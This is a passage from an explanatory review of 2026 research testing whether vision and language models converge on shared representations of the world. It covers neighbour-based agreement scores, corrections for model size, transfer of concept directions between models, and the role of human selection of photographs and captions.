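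Koepke, Zverev and colleagues enlarged the collection much further in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), comparing DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained without captions, with the language model OpenLLaMA. With ten neighbours, the score was 0.135 for 1,024 image–caption pairs and 0.008 for 15 million. Ten neighbours are about 1% of the smaller collection but less than a millionth of the larger one, so the larger test requires agreement on much finer distinctions. When the researchers counted the closest 1% at every collection size, the score stayed about the same. The two models therefore agree on broad categories, such as which pictures show cars, but not on which car is most like another. For a given car, the vision model may pick another in the same pose, while the language model may pick one of the same make.

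The score of 0.135 in the small collection is about 14 times what chance would give, while 0.008 in the enlarged collection is about 12,000 times chance. But two identical representations would score 1 in a collection of any size, so the fall in the score is evidence of real disagreement. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections.

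Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, measured how quickly agreement falls by enlarging a single set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384. With ten neighbours, the median score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The rates they measured imply the following for every tenfold increase in the number of photographs:

| Models compared | Share of the score that remains |
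|---|---|
| Two copies of a small language model, trained from different random starting points | 98% |
| Two vision models | 62% |
| A vision model and a language model | 27% |
| Unrelated models (chance) | 10% |

More detailed captions might close the gap, since a short caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Koepke and colleagues tested this with descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Agreement rose until the descriptions were 100 to 250 words long and then levelled off. On a measure dominated by the broadest differences between photographs, vision and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models. On a measure that ranks the distances between all photographs, they reached only 51–58%. Within single categories, however, they reached 77–85%, which doesn't quite fit the researchers'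 view that the models disagree mainly about fine detail.

### Correcting for the size of the models

Larger models' representations can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what the models have learned about the world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some measures of similarity rise when vectors have more dimensions, even if the vectors are random. Larger models also tend to have more layers, so researchers who report the best-matching pair of layers, as Huh and colleagues did, are more likely to find a good match by chance.

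Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that the photograph of a lemon might go with the caption for a net. They repeated the whole analysis on many shuffled versions, including the search for the best layers, and set a threshold that chance rarely exceeds. Then they rescaled the real score:

corrected score = (real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

A real score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, and any score below the threshold becomes 0.

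They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The neighbour score still rose with the ability of the language model, with a correlation near 0.85 both before and after. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), a global measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of items, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The researchers concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement, and named this the Aristotelian hypothesis after Plato's student. However, neighbours are close only relative to the other items in the set. The test counted ten out of 1,024 items as neighbours, which Koepke and colleagues consider a test of broad categories.

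*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that CKA differs from the neighbour score not only in covering the whole collection but also in depending on how far apart items are. The neighbour score depends only on which items are closest. For a global measure that ignores distances, the paper compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the items. The trees of larger models shared more links, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. When shared links also had to have similar lengths, agreement shrank and the trend flattened. At one setting, a link that was 10% longer in one model counted as only 0.39 of a link, and agreement fell to 35% of its original level.

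This suggests that models converge much more on which things belong together than on exact distances. But a spanning tree still largely reflects local structure, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that a vision model and a language model shared. The models also shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but this overlap showed no clear trend with size.

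Shi and colleagues also doubt that the correction shows a lack of global convergence. A layer whose vectors vary in many directions can get a high CKA by chance, and that layer may set the threshold even if the best real match is in another layer. In one family of three language models, the correction turned a rising trend into a falling one (the rank correlation with model size went from 0.68 to −0.85). When the researchers chose the layers in advance, the correction didn't reverse the trend in any of four families, so the overall arrangement may still be converging.

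Even the trend in neighbours can depend on how researchers prepare the data. The trend in the middle layers of another model family went from 0.84 to −0.92 when Shi and colleagues left out a step that caps extreme values in the vectors.

### Newer models and cleaner captions

The original trend also seemed to have stopped. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the Wikipedia images and found that recent ones agreed with DINOv2 much less than expected from their reasoning test scores.

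Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the captions explain much of this. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and calculated how strongly the neighbour score correlated with accuracy on the academic test MMLU:

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short, written by a model | 0.26 |
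| Short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| Detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| The same detailed captions, shortened to a tenth | 0.59 |

The lowest figure could easily be due to chance. Shortening the detailed captions made little difference, so describing what is visible seems to matter more than length. A Wikipedia caption may give a name and a date that nobody could learn from the photograph. Agreement also rose with accuracy on a science test, but not significantly with accuracy on arithmetic problems, which have less to do with what things look like.

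With better captions, the neighbour score reached just over 0.3. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, scored lower, while two models of the same kind reached about 0.5. These tests, which again used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, are good evidence that broad agreement is still increasing as language models improve. They don't contradict Koepke and colleagues' finding that the agreement breaks down at finer distinctions.

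### Moving a concept from one model to another

Two models can have the same neighbours without using them in the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested this with interventions. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's representations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then used 1,446 words to find the rotation that best matched the directions in Llama 3.1, a model trained only on text, to those in Qwen3-VL, which processes images and text.

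"Elephant" and "dog" were not among those words. The researchers subtracted Llama's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant", rotated the result and added it to Qwen's representation of a photograph of a dog. Qwen then identified the animal as an elephant.

Qwen had been trained on images paired with text, which could explain the match. Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with 19 image classifiers trained without text. Adding a rotated direction from a language model raised the score of the matching category above almost all others, even for categories they had not used to find the rotation. The transfer also worked from the classifiers to language models. This is stronger evidence of a shared arrangement than a neighbour score, but language still influenced the classifiers, because people had chosen the 1,000 categories and assigned the photographs to them.

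*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the match can never become exact, however large the models get, because images and captions contain different information. For example, a vision model gave two city photographs a similarity of 0.96 out of 1, but a language model gave their captions only 0.44. One caption mentioned red double-decker buses and the other an old building with a spire at night. Two captions about a small bird on a branch had a similarity of 0.97, while their photographs scored −0.06.

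Language models also did better than vision models on analogies, ranking the right answer among the top ten more than 75% of the time, compared with less than 45% for vision models. Many of the analogies were about countries and their capitals, and photographs of Paris and France don't show that one is the capital of the other.

Gideoni and colleagues also connected a vision model trained only on images to a language model, then trained the combination on captioned images that left out certain objects, such as pizzas and umbrellas. The combined model named those objects correctly 21.5% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the training included them, even though the vision model could already recognise the objects and the language model could already use their names. If the two models had arranged their representations in the same way, learning to match other objects to their names should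 have been enough for the combined model to name these too.

The results on elephants and pizzas can both be right. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation directly to the directions for hundreds of words, while Gideoni and colleagues relied on a less direct method, training with captions, to find a translation. An approximate match is also enough to turn a dog into an elephant, and Gideoni and colleagues rule out only a perfect match. They think partial agreement is likely.

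How models learn also affects how readily they arrive at the same representations. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if the data show the same world and the training pairs link the same states of that world. The proof covers models that learn by predicting abstract representations, the approach LeCun favours. In an experiment, such a model needed 21.6 million training samples to reach a level of agreement that required 900 million with next-token prediction.

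### What people photograph and describe

Agreement between models also follows human preferences. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, used 1,000 cases in which people had compared two computer-generated images for the same prompt. They measured how well weighted sums of the numbers in a vision model's vectors predicted the numbers in a language model's vectors, and the reverse. For every pair of models, the images that people preferred agreed better with the prompts. Captions with high CLIP scores for how well they matched a photograph also agreed better with it than captions with lower scores, although these scores are only a rough substitute for people's ratings.

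People may simply prefer the image that shows what the prompt asks for. In line with this, the models agree most when a picture clearly shows what its caption describes. Removing the main objects from photographs or scrambling the words of the captions reduced agreement, while turning the photographs grey had no significant effect.

People select pictures as well as words, which is a problem for every test of the hypothesis. They photograph faces, pets, food and famous buildings, put the subject in the middle of the frame and delete the blurred shots. They rarely publish photographs of dull things such as their carpets. Writers choose many of the same subjects for the same reasons. A vision model and a language model could therefore agree because both learned from what people find interesting, rather than because both recovered a structure that exists whether or not anyone pays attention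 to it.

Human choices affect which images models are trained and tested on. Meta assembled much of DINOv2's training set by searching the web for images that resembled those in existing collections such as ImageNet, whose categories are nouns from the WordNet database. The tests consist of images with captions, so they leave out whatever nobody described. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect broad agreement from overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues mention a related bias among developers, who often want systems to resemble people and may choose designs that do.

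Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models agree more with each other about common words than about rare ones. They attribute this to a lack of data, since models represent a word less precisely when it appears only a few times in their training data. If they are right, what people choose to write about determines which parts of the world models represent well enough to agree on, even where the structure they represent comes from the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) considers a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the statistics behind their observations without necessarily recovering reality. That version is compatible with models agreeing partly because people selected their data in similar ways, since this selection helps produce the observations.

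Images that nobody chose would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could train a vision model on recordings from cameras at random places and times, then test how closely it agrees with language models, using randomly selected frames and people's descriptions of them. If it agreed as closely as a model trained on the same number of published photographs, shared selection would explain little of the agreement.

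People's choices about what to photograph and what to write about are unlikely to explain why images and text produce similar arrangements of colours. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in small photographs. The result resembled both the arrangement language models learn from text and the way people perceive colours. People had chosen the photographs, which show only ten kinds of animal and vehicle. But a camera pointed almost anywhere would record many of the same combinations, because light and shadow give most surfaces several similar shades.
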